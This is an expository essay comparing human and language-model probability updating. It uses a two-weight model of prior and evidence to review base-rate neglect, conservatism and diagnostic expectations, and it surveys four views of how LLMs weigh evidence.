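# Do language models overweight diagnostic evidence as human forecasters do?

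## What it means to overweight evidence

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, specifies how much evidence should change a belief. Psychologists have compared human judgment with the rule since the 1960s. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) traces the work to Ward Edwards and his students, who asked people to guess which of two urns a handful of poker chips had come from. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered the best-known explanation of people's errors, which is that they judge by representativeness, or how well a case fits a type. A striking detail can therefore change their beliefs more than it should. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give numerical estimates for diagnoses, elections and prices too. They learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same error.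 They may also make a different one, or none. Testing this requires a careful definition of overweighting and a little algebra.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior, or base rate, is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. They are linked by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence is diagnostic when this ratio differs from 1, and only diagnostic evidence should change belief. The rule for updating the prior is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4.

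posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1% of people have a disease. A test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and for 10% of those who don't (its false-positive rate), so a positive result is 8 times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds after a positive result are 8 to 99, which is a probability of about 7.5%. The same answer comes from counting people. Of 10,000 people, 100 are sick, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 990 also test positive. That makes 1,070 positive results, of which 80, or about 7.5%, are from sick people. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the same figures for breast cancer screening and note that the answer often surprises physicians.

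### Two weights

Actual judges may let the prior or the evidence count for too much or too little. The formula that researchers commonly use to describe this underlies the experiments of Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*:

judged odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

Bayes' rule is the case where the prior weight *a* and the evidence weight *b* both equal 1. Base-rate neglect is a prior weight below 1. An evidence weight above 1 is likelihood exaggeration, and one below 1 is conservatism. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a researcher with enough judgments can estimate both weights by ordinary regression. Benjamin uses the weights only to describe departures from the rule, so *b* = 2 does not imply that a person mentally squares the evidence term.

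Three faulty judges who see the positive test result would each give a different probability of disease. The first has *b* = 2, so it treats the likelihood ratio of 8 as 64 and gets odds of 64 to 99, or about 39%. The second has *a* = 0.5, so it treats prior odds of 1 to 99 as roughly 1 to 10 and answers about 45%. The third ignores the prior altogether and answers about 89%, which would be right if half the population had the disease.

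All of these judges overreact, meaning their beliefs move more than the evidence warrants. But overreaction can have different causes, and it can occur even when the evidence weight is below 1. A judge with *a* = *b* = 0.5 underweights the test and still answers 22%, three times the correct figure, because underweighting the prior has a larger effect. If the disease has a 50% base rate, the same judge underreacts, answering 74% when the correct answer is 89%. This is why Benjamin insists that the absolute size of each weight matters, as well as their relative size. He sees no conflict between the evidence that people neglect base rates and the evidence that they usually infer too little from what they observe.

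### Why one answer cannot identify the error

A single answer can't determine both weights, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. The 39% and 45% above are already close, and a judge with a correct prior weight and *b* = 2.1 would also answer 45%, as would one with *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 1.55. The 89% from the judge who ignores the prior could also come from someone who gives the prior its correct weight and has an evidence weight of 3.2.

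The experimenter has to change the question, as in the table below, because more answers to the same question would not help. The "worthless" test in the table comes back positive equally often in sick and healthy people.

| Judge | Positive test, 1% prior | Positive test, 50% prior | Worthless test, 1% prior | Negative test, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 7.5% | 89% | 1% | 0.2% |
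| Likelihood exaggeration (*a* = 1, *b* = 2) | 39% | 98.5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Base-rate neglect (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 1) | 45% | 89% | 9% | 2.2% |
| Prior ignored (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) | 89% | 89% | 50% | 18% |

At a 50% prior, the prior odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the prior weight has no effect. Both neglecters give the right answer, and only the exaggerator is wrong. When the test is worthless, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the evidence weight has no effect and any movement away from 1% must come from the prior weight. In the last column, a negative result should lower the probability of disease, but the judge with *a* = 0.5 raises it from 1% to 2.2%, because discounting the prior raises the probability more than the negative result lowers it. Benjamin reports that this "moderation effect" appears in data on human judgment.

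A convenient way to measure the prior weight is to change the stated base rate while keeping the evidence fixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses as its benchmark an ideal observer in a stable environment, whose log odds shift by exactly the change in the log prior odds when it is told a new base rate. Raising the base rate from 1% to 50% should therefore multiply the judged odds by 99, whatever the test result was. If the judged odds rise only tenfold, the prior weight *a* is about 0.5.

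The strength of the evidence also has to vary, because *b* may not be constant. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people problems with equal priors and 16 different strengths of evidence. Their subjects treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were, and strong signals as weaker than they were. The estimated switch from overweighting to underweighting came at a signal that is right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. An experimenter could therefore conclude that people underweight evidence by using only tests like the one in the disease example, or that they overweight it by using only weak tests.

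Some judges repeat or subtract numbers from the problem without weighing the evidence against the prior. von Felten and colleagues note that physicians often report a test's sensitivity as if it were the probability of disease, or else the difference between the sensitivity and the specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative). Here those answers would be 80%, and 80 minus 90, which a physician would presumably state as 10%. A researcher who assumed *b* = 1 and fitted the formula to the 80% would record a plausible prior weight of 0.15, even though the physician never used the prior. Changing the false-positive rate would expose the mistake, since the physician's answer would stay at 80%. A symmetric problem, in which the test is right 80% of the time for sick and healthy people alike, would hide it, because ignoring the prior and repeating the test's accuracy both give 80%.

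Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, divides this mistake into two skipped steps. A judge must multiply the sensitivity by how common the disease is (1%) and divide by how common a positive result is (10.7%). Someone who skips both steps is left with 80%. The frequency of positive results cancels in the odds form, so a study that only has people choose between two diagnoses after one test result cannot detect whether they skipped the division. Shavit also points out that underreaction is as ambiguous as overreaction. A judge who says 3% in the disease example may have an evidence weight of 0.54 or a prior weight of 1.2.

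Causes outside the formula can also raise *b*, so a fitted *b* above 1 is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it seems. Someone who seems to update too much might be an optimist who has received good news, or might find the news persuasive because it confirms an earlier opinion. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024) had participants watch balls being drawn from an urn and report a whole distribution of beliefs about the share of red balls after each of two sets of draws. With only the two weights in the model, the group as a whole showed both base-rate neglect and an excessive evidence weight. Once the model also allowed for other distortions, such as reading too much into streaks, the excessive evidence weight disappeared and the base-rate neglect remained.

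### Overconfidence and calibration

Overweighting is an error in how a judge updates her belief, while overconfidence is an error in the belief she ends up with. Benjamin complains that the word "overconfidence" covers several distinct biases, including excessive certainty and too favourable a view of oneself. A judge can overweight evidence and still end up underconfident. If the same patient is tested repeatedly, with independent errors, and every result is positive, the correct probabilities after the first four tests are 7.5%, 39%, 84% and 97.6%. The judge with *a* = 0.5, who discounts her current belief at every update, says 45%, 88%, 95.5% and 97.4%. She is far too sure at first and slightly too unsure by the fourth test, and no number of positive results will take her past 98.5%.

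Calibration is also distinct from evidence weight. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls a predictor calibrated if a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct. A doctor who never looks at the test and tells every patient "1%" meets this standard perfectly, although her evidence weight is zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives a similar example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day of the year, and treats calibration as a minimal requirement.

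Opposite errors can also cancel in an average. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a test is right 80% of the time for both ill and healthy patients. The correct probability of illness is 80% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one, but a judge with *b* = 2 gives 94% and 6%. Her average forecast is 50%, which matches the share of patients who are ill, even though every forecast is too extreme. Grouping her forecasts by value reveals the error, since only 80% of the patients she put at 94% are ill.

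However, grouping will not catch every fault in updating. Suppose a doctor runs two independent tests for the 1% disease and forgets the first result when she sees the second. After a positive and then a negative result, she drops from 7.5% to 0.2%, although the two results together warrant 1.8%. Yet each set of forecasts is calibrated on its own. Of all the patients she puts at 0.2% after the second test, 0.2% are ill. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) prove in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that a calibrated sequence of forecasts for one event must be a martingale, meaning that the expected value of the next forecast always equals the current one. The doctor fails this stricter standard because her patients at 7.5% after the first test average only 1.3% after the second.

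Random error also complicates the comparison, because it can make a judge look overconfident even when both of her weights are right. Suppose her numbers scatter around the right answers with no tendency to be high or low. Her highest numbers will still be too high on average, because some of them are high by accident. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) distinguishes calibrated from unbiased estimates, and adds that the two nearly coincide when the errors are small.

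The usual overall measure of forecasts is the Brier score, which Brier (1950) introduced for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. If everyone in the disease example takes the test once, a judge who follows Bayes' rule can expect a score of 0.0094, and the doctor who says "1%" to everybody can expect 0.0099. The judge with *b* = 2 can expect 0.020, and the one with *a* = 0.5 can expect 0.024. Both would do better by ignoring the test and saying "1%" to everybody, but their scores don't show which weight was wrong.

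With real events, nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a piece of news. Augenblick and colleagues get around this with a property that any Bayesian's beliefs must have. If uncertainty is measured by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%, the expected squared change in belief must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. In the disease example, both are 0.0005 for a judge who follows Bayes' rule. For the judge with *b* = 2, the expected squared change is 0.016, and her expected uncertainty rises. Such excess movement indicates overreaction even when nobody knows the right answer, but it doesn't show which weight produced it.

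### Where a language model's probability comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a user asks how likely it is that a patient is ill, the model may write "8%", which is its stated probability. Digits are also tokens with their own probabilities, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses these to average over the ten digits that could have come first after the decimal point. Researchers can instead read the token probability of an answer such as "yes" or "no", which may be well calibrated when the stated number is not. Treating the odds between two such words as a posterior is an idealization, as *Represented but misread* acknowledges, because the base models it examines, which were trained only to predict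 text, put only about half of their probability on the two answer words.

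## How human forecasters weigh evidence

The best-known evidence that people give too much weight to vivid descriptions comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They argued that people who judge by representativeness, or how well a case fits a type, will ignore how common an outcome is and how reliable the description is, since neither affects the fit.

In a 1973 study, Kahneman and Tversky used a personality sketch of Tom W., a fictional graduate student described as intelligent, orderly, uncreative and fond of corny puns. One group estimated what share of American graduate students were in each of nine fields. A second group ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. A third group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The likelihood ranking had a correlation of 0.97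 with the similarity ranking and −0.65 with the estimated shares. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the first group had estimated that almost three times as many students were in humanities and education. The psychology students were told that the sketch came from projective personality tests, yet they expected predictions based on such tests to be right only 23% of the time.

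Kahneman and Tversky also told the students that Tom was in fact training to teach handicapped children, and asked them to explain his choice. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be wrong (*On the Psychology of Prediction*, 1972, an earlier version of the same work).

### Engineers and lawyers

Unlike rankings, the engineer-lawyer study in the 1973 paper lets us estimate how much weight people gave the prior. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men was Jack, a careful, conservative father of four with no interest in politics, who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

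Only the base rate differed between the groups, so we can estimate how much weight people gave it without knowing how much more common Jack's hobbies are among engineers than among lawyers. The prior odds were 7/3 in one group and 3/7 in the other, so the first group's judged odds should have been 5.44 times the second's. The average answers were 55% and 50%, which makes the odds only 1.22 times as high. That implies a prior weight of about 0.12. The figure is rough because it comes from averages over several descriptions, and a given change in odds moves a probability less when that probability is near 0 or 100%.

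When people in the same study were given no description, they gave the right answers, 30% and 70%, so their prior weight was 1. They also read about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and motivation whose colleagues liked him. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to give no information about his profession, and the median answer was 50% in both groups, a prior weight of 0. People evidently knew how to use a base rate but ignored it when given a worthless description, so no single value of *a* can describe their answers to both questions.

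However, the study, the most famous demonstration of representativeness, shows that people neglect base rates, not that they exaggerate the evidence. It varies only the prior, so it measures only how much weight people give the prior. They could have been reading too much or too little into Jack's hobbies.

Researchers also dispute whether people accepted that the descriptions were a random sample. The base rate matters only if they were, and Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, argue that people's use of it depends on whether they picture the problem that way. Neglect is considerably weaker when participants watch the random draw or make it themselves. I think this limits the finding more than it overturns it, since a reader of a written problem usually has only the author's word that the sampling was random.

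### Conservatism and Grether's regression

Before this work, most psychologists thought that people changed their beliefs too little in response to evidence. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013, a reprint of a 1968 paper) summarizes the urn experiments as showing that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should. That corresponds to an evidence weight between 0.2 and 0.5. At those weights, a chip that should raise a belief from 50% to 70% would raise it to between 54% and 60%. Edwards thought the main cause was that people understood what each chip meant on its own but could not combine the evidence from several chips correctly.

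Conservatism doesn't contradict the engineer-lawyer study, which didn't measure the evidence weight. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which conservatism stayed the same as the amount of data grew, as a fixed evidence weight would imply. But it shrank when each piece of data was less diagnostic, which a fixed weight cannot explain.

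Grether tested both weights together. He thought the psychological evidence was flawed, and he used the two-weight formula to restate the psychologists' prediction that people give the prior less weight than the evidence. A regression can separate the two weights only if the priors and the likelihood ratios vary independently across problems. If strong evidence always came with a low base rate, for instance, putting too much weight on the evidence would look much like putting too little on the base rate.

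Grether's results supported the psychologists for subjects who were inexperienced or had no money at stake. For other subjects, the evidence was less clear. Shavit reports that El-Gamal and Grether (1995) sorted subjects into types, some of which neglected the prior while others overused it. An average weight may therefore describe few people, and the human pattern depends partly on who took the test and what they were paid for accuracy.

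### Diagnostic expectations

Economists later turned representativeness into a formal model called diagnostic expectations, developed mainly by Nicola Gennaioli, Pedro Bordalo and Andrei Shleifer. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, describe its central assumption, which is that people overweight whatever the news has made more likely. A parameter, θ (theta), sets the size of the distortion. For a hypothesis H, the judged probability is proportional to

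P(H given the evidence) × [P(H given the evidence) / P(H)]^θ

The term in brackets measures how much more probable H has become, taking the earlier belief as the reference. With two hypotheses, dividing the expression for H by the one for its rival gives

judged odds = posterior odds × (posterior odds / prior odds)^θ

By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds divided by the prior odds are the likelihood ratio, so

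judged odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1+θ)

Diagnostic expectations thus predict *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 + θ, which means that people exaggerate the likelihood but do not neglect the base rate. In the disease example, someone with θ = 1 would give the same 39% as the judge with *b* = 2.

The model therefore fails to reproduce the study that inspired it. It predicts that the judged odds in the two engineer-lawyer groups should differ 5.44-fold, just as Bayes' rule does. It also predicts answers of 30% and 70% for Dick, because a likelihood ratio of 1 raised to any power is still 1. Changing the reference belief doesn't obviously help. If it were fixed and did not depend on the stated base rate, both weights would become 1 + θ, and the model would predict that people overuse the base rate. So evidence that a judge neglects base rates is not evidence for diagnostic expectations, although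 both are called representativeness.

For numerical forecasts, the model becomes

judged forecast = rational forecast + θ × (latest change in the rational forecast)

This follows from the same formula when beliefs form a bell curve and the news moves its centre without changing its width. Exaggerating what has become more likely then pushes the centre further in the same direction. Suppose a number has a long-run average of 75, and 60% of any deviation from the average carries over to the next period. If the number unexpectedly rises from 75 to 80, the rational forecast for the next period rises from 75 to 78. A forecaster with θ = 0.5 would forecast 79.5.

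The exaggeration applies only to the latest news. If the next piece of news is uninformative, the rational forecast doesn't change, the second term is zero, and the judged forecast returns to the rational one. The person with θ = 1 would fall back from 39% to 7.5%, while a judge who updates step by step with *b* = 2 would stay at 39%. Researchers can't tell these two judges apart using one-shot problems. The return comes later if people compare the present with a more distant past, a possibility that Duffy and colleagues mention but don't test.

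### Why people both overreact and underreact

People tend to underreact when the experimenter states the prior and the reliability of the evidence, while professional forecasters, households and investors overreact in surveys. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) point out this contrast and favour Ba, Bohren and Imas's explanation that it comes from complexity. People can represent an urn problem in full, but an economy is so complex that they rely on a simplified picture of it. In *Huge if True*, Graeber, Roth and colleagues (2026) summarize the later version of Ba, Bohren and Imas's work as showing how such simplified pictures can make people overreact to surprising news.

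Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overweight signals that are right less than 64% of the time and underweight stronger ones, so both errors can occur within one simple task. The proposed reason is that people can see which way a signal points but are unsure how strong it is, so they shade their estimate of its strength towards something typical. Suppose a judge measures strength by the log of the likelihood ratio, and takes the geometric mean of the signal's true strength and that of a 64% signal. Starting from even odds, she would answer 57.5% after a signal that is right 54% of the time, and 75% after one that is right 90% of the time. The same rule gives her an evidence weight of about 1.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

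This fits Phillips and Edwards's finding that conservatism, the tendency to update beliefs too little, is weaker when the data are less diagnostic. It also fits Griffin and Tversky's (1992) distinction between how extreme a sample is and how large it is. Suppose one urn is 60% red chips and the other is 40% red. Drawing 4 red chips out of 5 is as good evidence for the 60% urn as drawing 10 out of 17, because both samples contain three more red chips than non-red ones. Either sample should raise a 50% belief in the 60% urn to 77%. But people respond more to the proportion than to the sample size, so the first sample is likely to seem more convincing.

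Graeber and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task directly. Almost 900 Americans with stock trading accounts read earnings figures for real companies and forecast how the share prices would react. About half had to answer within 40 seconds and read extra text about the company. These conditions reduced their sensitivity to the earnings news by about a quarter over the whole range, but increased it by about a quarter for results close to what analysts had expected, which a general tendency to underreact cannot explain.

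Still, a response that flattens as news gets bigger is not always a mistake. An investor may reasonably suspect that an enormous earnings surprise reflects a one-off event and has little bearing on the company's value. Graeber and colleagues show that a perfect Bayesian who is unsure how earnings translate into value would respond this way, and they regard the flattening alone as weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The pattern in Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler is easier to call an error, because the correct strength of each signal followed from the stated odds.

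von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest a reason why underreaction might be the more common error, which is that it is safer. Take a 50% prior and a test that is right 80% of the time. After a positive result, a judge with *b* = 2 believes 94%, so she would accept a bet that wins $1 if the patient is ill and loses $9 if not. At the true probability of 80%, she loses $1 on average, and a hostile bookmaker can raise the stakes without limit. A judge who underreacts can also accept a bad bet after one test result. But her belief lies between the prior and the correct answer, so she would accept the same bet after the opposite result, when it is favourable, and von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that the gains are always at least as large as the losses. This shows why a cautious rule might survive, though not that people adopted it for that reason.

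### Clues in a story

*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) found an evidence weight well above 1 and a prior weight well below 1 in the same people. In the experiment, 379 participants at the University of Siena judged which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, or which of two urns was in use. Each person reported a probability, then received ten pieces of information and reported again after each. Participants knew that each clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the true culprit, a 30% chance of pointing to the other suspect, and a 25% chance of being uninformative. An informative clue therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should raise a belief from 50% to 60%.

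The three versions differed in how participants received the uninformative items. The table shows the weights implied by regressions on all the reports, and the share of participants whose answers best fitted a rule of returning to 50% after an uninformative item and otherwise updating smoothly.

| Version | Uninformative item | Prior weight *a* | Evidence weight *b* | People who reset to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
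| Story | A detail about the investigation | 0.58 | 2.2 | 37% |
| Urn | A white ball | 0.62 | 1.6 | 22% |
| Story, no details | A message that there was no new information | 0.74 | 1.6 | 9% |

Clues that agreed with a person's existing opinion had an additional effect on top of these weights, so how closely confident people followed Bayes' rule depended on which clue came next. In the story version, someone at 90% who received another clue against the same suspect would move to about 92%, close to the correct 93%. If the clue pointed to the other suspect, they would fall to 59%, when the correct answer is 86%.

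A clue with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is right 60% of the time. This is below the 64% crossover between overweighting and underweighting, so Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler would also predict that people overweight the evidence here. The prior weights may be somewhat too low, because the regression uses each person's previous report as their prior, and random error in those reports pushes the estimate down.

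But random error doesn't explain the resets. Many participants in the story version went to exactly 50% after an irrelevant detail, even when their previous belief was far from 50%, and their next reports were consistent with starting again from there. The message saying there was no new information rarely had this effect. This closely resembles the difference between Dick and the man with no description. In both experiments, people kept the prior when they knew they had learned nothing, but often dropped it after receiving an irrelevant detail. Albertazzi and colleagues suggest that extra details make people unsure how to read the evidence they already have, but did not measure this.

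### Individual and average forecasts

The direction of the error can also depend on whether researchers study individual forecasters or the group. Duffy and colleagues had 124 students at the University of Osaka forecast a number over 40 periods. The students knew the rule that generated the number, including its long-run average of 75 and its persistence, which is the share of any deviation from that average that carries over to the next period. Persistence was 0 for half of the students and 0.6 for the rest. In two of the four groups, each student also saw a private, noisy reading of the current number before each forecast.

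The test regresses the forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast) on the latest forecast revision. A negative slope means that people who raised their forecasts tended to raise them too much, and a positive slope means they tended to raise them too little.

| | Individual forecasts | Median forecast of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Private readings, persistence 0 | −0.31 | +0.65 |
| Private readings, persistence 0.6 | −0.32 | +0.76 |
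| No readings, persistence 0 | −0.68 | −0.93 |
| No readings, persistence 0.6 | −0.38 | −0.46 |

When students had private readings, they overreacted individually, but their average forecast underreacted. Suppose the number is 6 higher than expected, so the readings scatter around +6. In this experiment the noise was as large as the shocks to the number, so each student should raise her forecast by only half of her reading. If the students overreact and raise their forecasts by 60% of their readings, the average forecast rises by 3.6. The noise that justified their caution cancels out in the average, so the average forecast is still 2.4 too low. Without private readings there is no such noise to cancel, and the average forecast overreacted too.

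Researchers who compare a language model with people should use individual forecasters as the benchmark, not a published consensus. The average of many answers from one model to the same question isn't comparable to a consensus, because every answer draws on the same information.

The experiment also tested diagnostic expectations. In the group with private readings, the slope at a persistence of 0.6 would imply a θ of about 0.6 under the model's formula. But the model predicts a slope of zero when persistence is 0, because today's news then has no bearing on tomorrow's value, and the actual slope was almost the same as at 0.6. Duffy and colleagues conclude that people mainly overestimate persistence. With private readings, the students forecast as if persistence were 0.54 when it was 0, and 0.68 when it was 0.6. The second estimate is too imprecise to rule out the true value, so the evidence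 for their conclusion comes largely from the series with no persistence and from the group without readings, whose forecasts implied a persistence of 0.76 when it was 0.6. Afrouzi and colleagues also found more overreaction for less persistent series in an earlier experiment.

Carelessness alone would make the individual slopes negative, because accidentally typing too high a forecast changes a student's revision and her error in opposite directions. In the group with no readings and no persistence, the right forecast was always 75, and random error alone would give a slope of −0.5. The actual slope was more negative than that, and the median forecast, in which individual mistakes largely cancel, also overreacted. So the students shared a real bias, but part of the measured overreaction is probably noise.

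### What "the way people do" would require of a model

A language model could overweight evidence without making the human error. To resemble people, it would have to match them in three respects:

1. **Direction.** The model's prior weight should be below 1, and far below 1 when the evidence describes a person. An evidence weight above 1 is not enough, since people's evidence weights range from about 0.2 in Edwards's summary to about 2 in the theft story. A model with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 would fit diagnostic expectations but not the engineer-lawyer study.
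2. **Dependence on signal strength.** The evidence weight should fall as the evidence gets stronger, from above 1 for weak signals to below 1 for strong ones. In simple problems with even priors, the switch should come near a likelihood ratio of 1.8. A model that doubled the strength of every signal would be making a different mistake.
3. **Dependence on stereotype.** The model's probabilities should follow how well a description fits a type, even when the base rates point the other way. A description like Dick's should pull its answer towards 50%, while a plain statement that nothing is known about the man should leave the answer at the base rate.

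## Four views of how language models weigh evidence

Researchers hold roughly four views on whether language models overweight diagnostic evidence as people do. Some think models inherit representativeness from human-written text. Others think the error is fading as models improve. A third group thinks models make the opposite mistake and update too little on new evidence. A fourth thinks models make errors of their own, which can look human because of noise or wording. Most of these researchers don't state their views in terms of the prior weight *a* and the evidence weight *b*, so one has to infer their predictions for each.

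### Inheritance

A language model learns by predicting the next word in text written mostly by people. If people judge by representativeness, a model that predicts their writing well should do the same.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?*, argue that language models have learned a rule of probability that they fail to apply to stories. Their example is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. People tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model may correctly answer that P(B) is greater than P(A and B), and then choose the feminist bank teller when the same question is posed as a story.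 If they are right, teaching a model more statistics would not be enough to prevent the mistake.

The Linda problem states no odds, but the two weights still apply to it. Suppose that 5% of bank tellers are active feminists, and that the description is ten times as likely to fit one of them as to fit another teller. The description is then 6.9 times as probable for a feminist bank teller as for bank tellers in general, but feminist bank tellers are a twentieth as common. The probability that Linda is a feminist bank teller should therefore be 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.34, times the probability that she is a bank teller. A judge who gets a ratio above 1 commits the fallacy. This happens if *b* = 1 and *a* is below about 0.64, or if *a* = 1 and *b* is above about 1.55. The fallacy is a sign of judging by resemblance, but it doesn't show which weight is wrong.

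Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, extend the argument to numerical data. They claim that GPT-4 predicts that recent stock returns will continue, as human investors do, although returns over a few weeks tend to reverse. When they asked the model which biases investors have, it listed extrapolation and recency bias and defined them correctly. They conclude that the biases are "deeply rooted in the training process", and that developers could not filter out every biased text without damaging the model. They concede that further training on specialized data or having the model write code to analyse the numbers might help.

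Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped fine-tuning data between models and concluded that a model's pattern of biases comes mainly from its original training. This is consistent with models inheriting biases from human text but doesn't establish it, since other differences between the original models, such as architecture, would also survive the swap. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, traces cognitive biases partly to human text and reports that a bias removed in one context often returns in another.

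If models inherit the human error, both of their weights should show the human pattern, and their forecasts of number series should follow the latest change too closely.

### Improvement

Human text also contains statistics textbooks, and a model that can calculate doesn't have to answer by resemblance. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who is More Bayesian* that GPT-3.5 usually ignored the prior, GPT-4 used Bayes' rule but made mistakes in the algebra, and GPT-4o mostly got the calculation right. On this view, the early errors came from a lack of skill, so as models improve, both weights should approach 1 and random error should shrink.

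Mu and colleagues had models guess which of two cages a sample of balls came from. They chose this task partly because of Grether's objection that experimenters can't control how much information a verbal description conveys. This is a good objection to estimates of the evidence weight, but a weaker one to estimates of the prior weight, which the engineer-lawyer study could measure anyway.

Mu and colleagues define representativeness as giving the prior less weight than the evidence (*a* < *b*), and conservatism as the reverse. By these definitions, a judge with *a* = *b* = 0.5 shows neither bias, although she overreacts in the disease example. She would also always choose the likelier cage, because halving both weights never moves a probability across 50%. Mu and colleagues collected models' choices, which can show whether the weights are in the right proportion, and their stated probabilities,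 which alone can show whether both weights are close to 1.

*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) also claims that larger models are generally less susceptible to cognitive biases, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) claims that they update more consistently with Bayes' rule. Proponents of this view can also point out that much of the evidence for inheritance is old. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which current models have long overtaken. But models that improve on problems with a known method may not improve on problems where they must recognize unprompted that a base rate matters.

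### Underreaction

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) claim in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* that models often revise a forecast in the right direction after reading news, but by much too little. They explain this by saying that models treat the news as "mere retrieval context", meaning text in which to look things up, and not as a reason to change a probability. The natural way to express this in terms of weights is an evidence weight below 1 and a prior weight of about 1. A prior weight above 1 would also hold a forecast in place when the prior is far from 50%, and Yuan and colleagues don't try to distinguish between these two possibilities.

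Their argument depends on knowing how far a forecast should move. They use the change in the combined forecast of users on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and defend this choice over scoring forecasts against the outcome. Suppose a weak piece of news justifies moving from 60% to 65%. If the event then doesn't happen, scoring against the outcome would penalize a forecaster for a sensible revision.

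If anything, the crowd may be too lenient a standard. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, the median forecast underreacted when people had private information, so a model that moves less than a crowd could be even further from the right answer than it seems. But the crowd has usually seen more than the model. Suppose four equally strong reports move the crowd from 60% to 75%. Together they double the odds, so each has a likelihood ratio of about 1.19. A perfect Bayesian who started at 60% and read only the last report would move to 64%, and would seem to have made about a quarter of the correct revision. Yuan and colleagues also tested the model on the whole series of updates, which partly answers this objection, although people on Metaculus can still read far more than headlines.

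Studies of other kinds of task offer some support. Imran and colleagues report that every model they tested updated too little, and say that the reason is unclear. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) claims that models' updates begin at about the right size and shrink over a long game. But *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) claims that models searching for promising experiments overreact to new data.

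### Noise and wording

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models make different reasoning errors from people. A related argument is that much apparent bias comes from random variation and from how researchers word the question. The two claims are separate, since noise could distort human and machine answers in the same way.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, discuss two models of how this could happen. One is the Bayesian Sampler, in which a judge has coherent beliefs but can consult them only by drawing a few samples from memory. Because the sample is small, she moves her estimate towards 50%. If *p* is her underlying probability, *N* the number of samples and *k* the strength of this caution, then

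average answer = (*N* × *p* + *k*) / (*N* + 2*k*)

With ten samples and *k* = 1, she in effect adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to her sample. Suppose her underlying beliefs in the disease example follow Bayes' rule exactly. After a positive test, her average answer is then about 15% when the base rate is 1% (it should be 7.5%) and 82% when the base rate is 50% (it should be 89%), so she seems to overreact in the first case and underreact in the second. A researcher who fitted the two-weight formula to these averages would get *a* = 0.72 and *b* = 0.74, and might report both base-rate neglect and conservatism. In the other model, the judge misreads some of her samples, and she would give the same average answers if she misread one in twelve.

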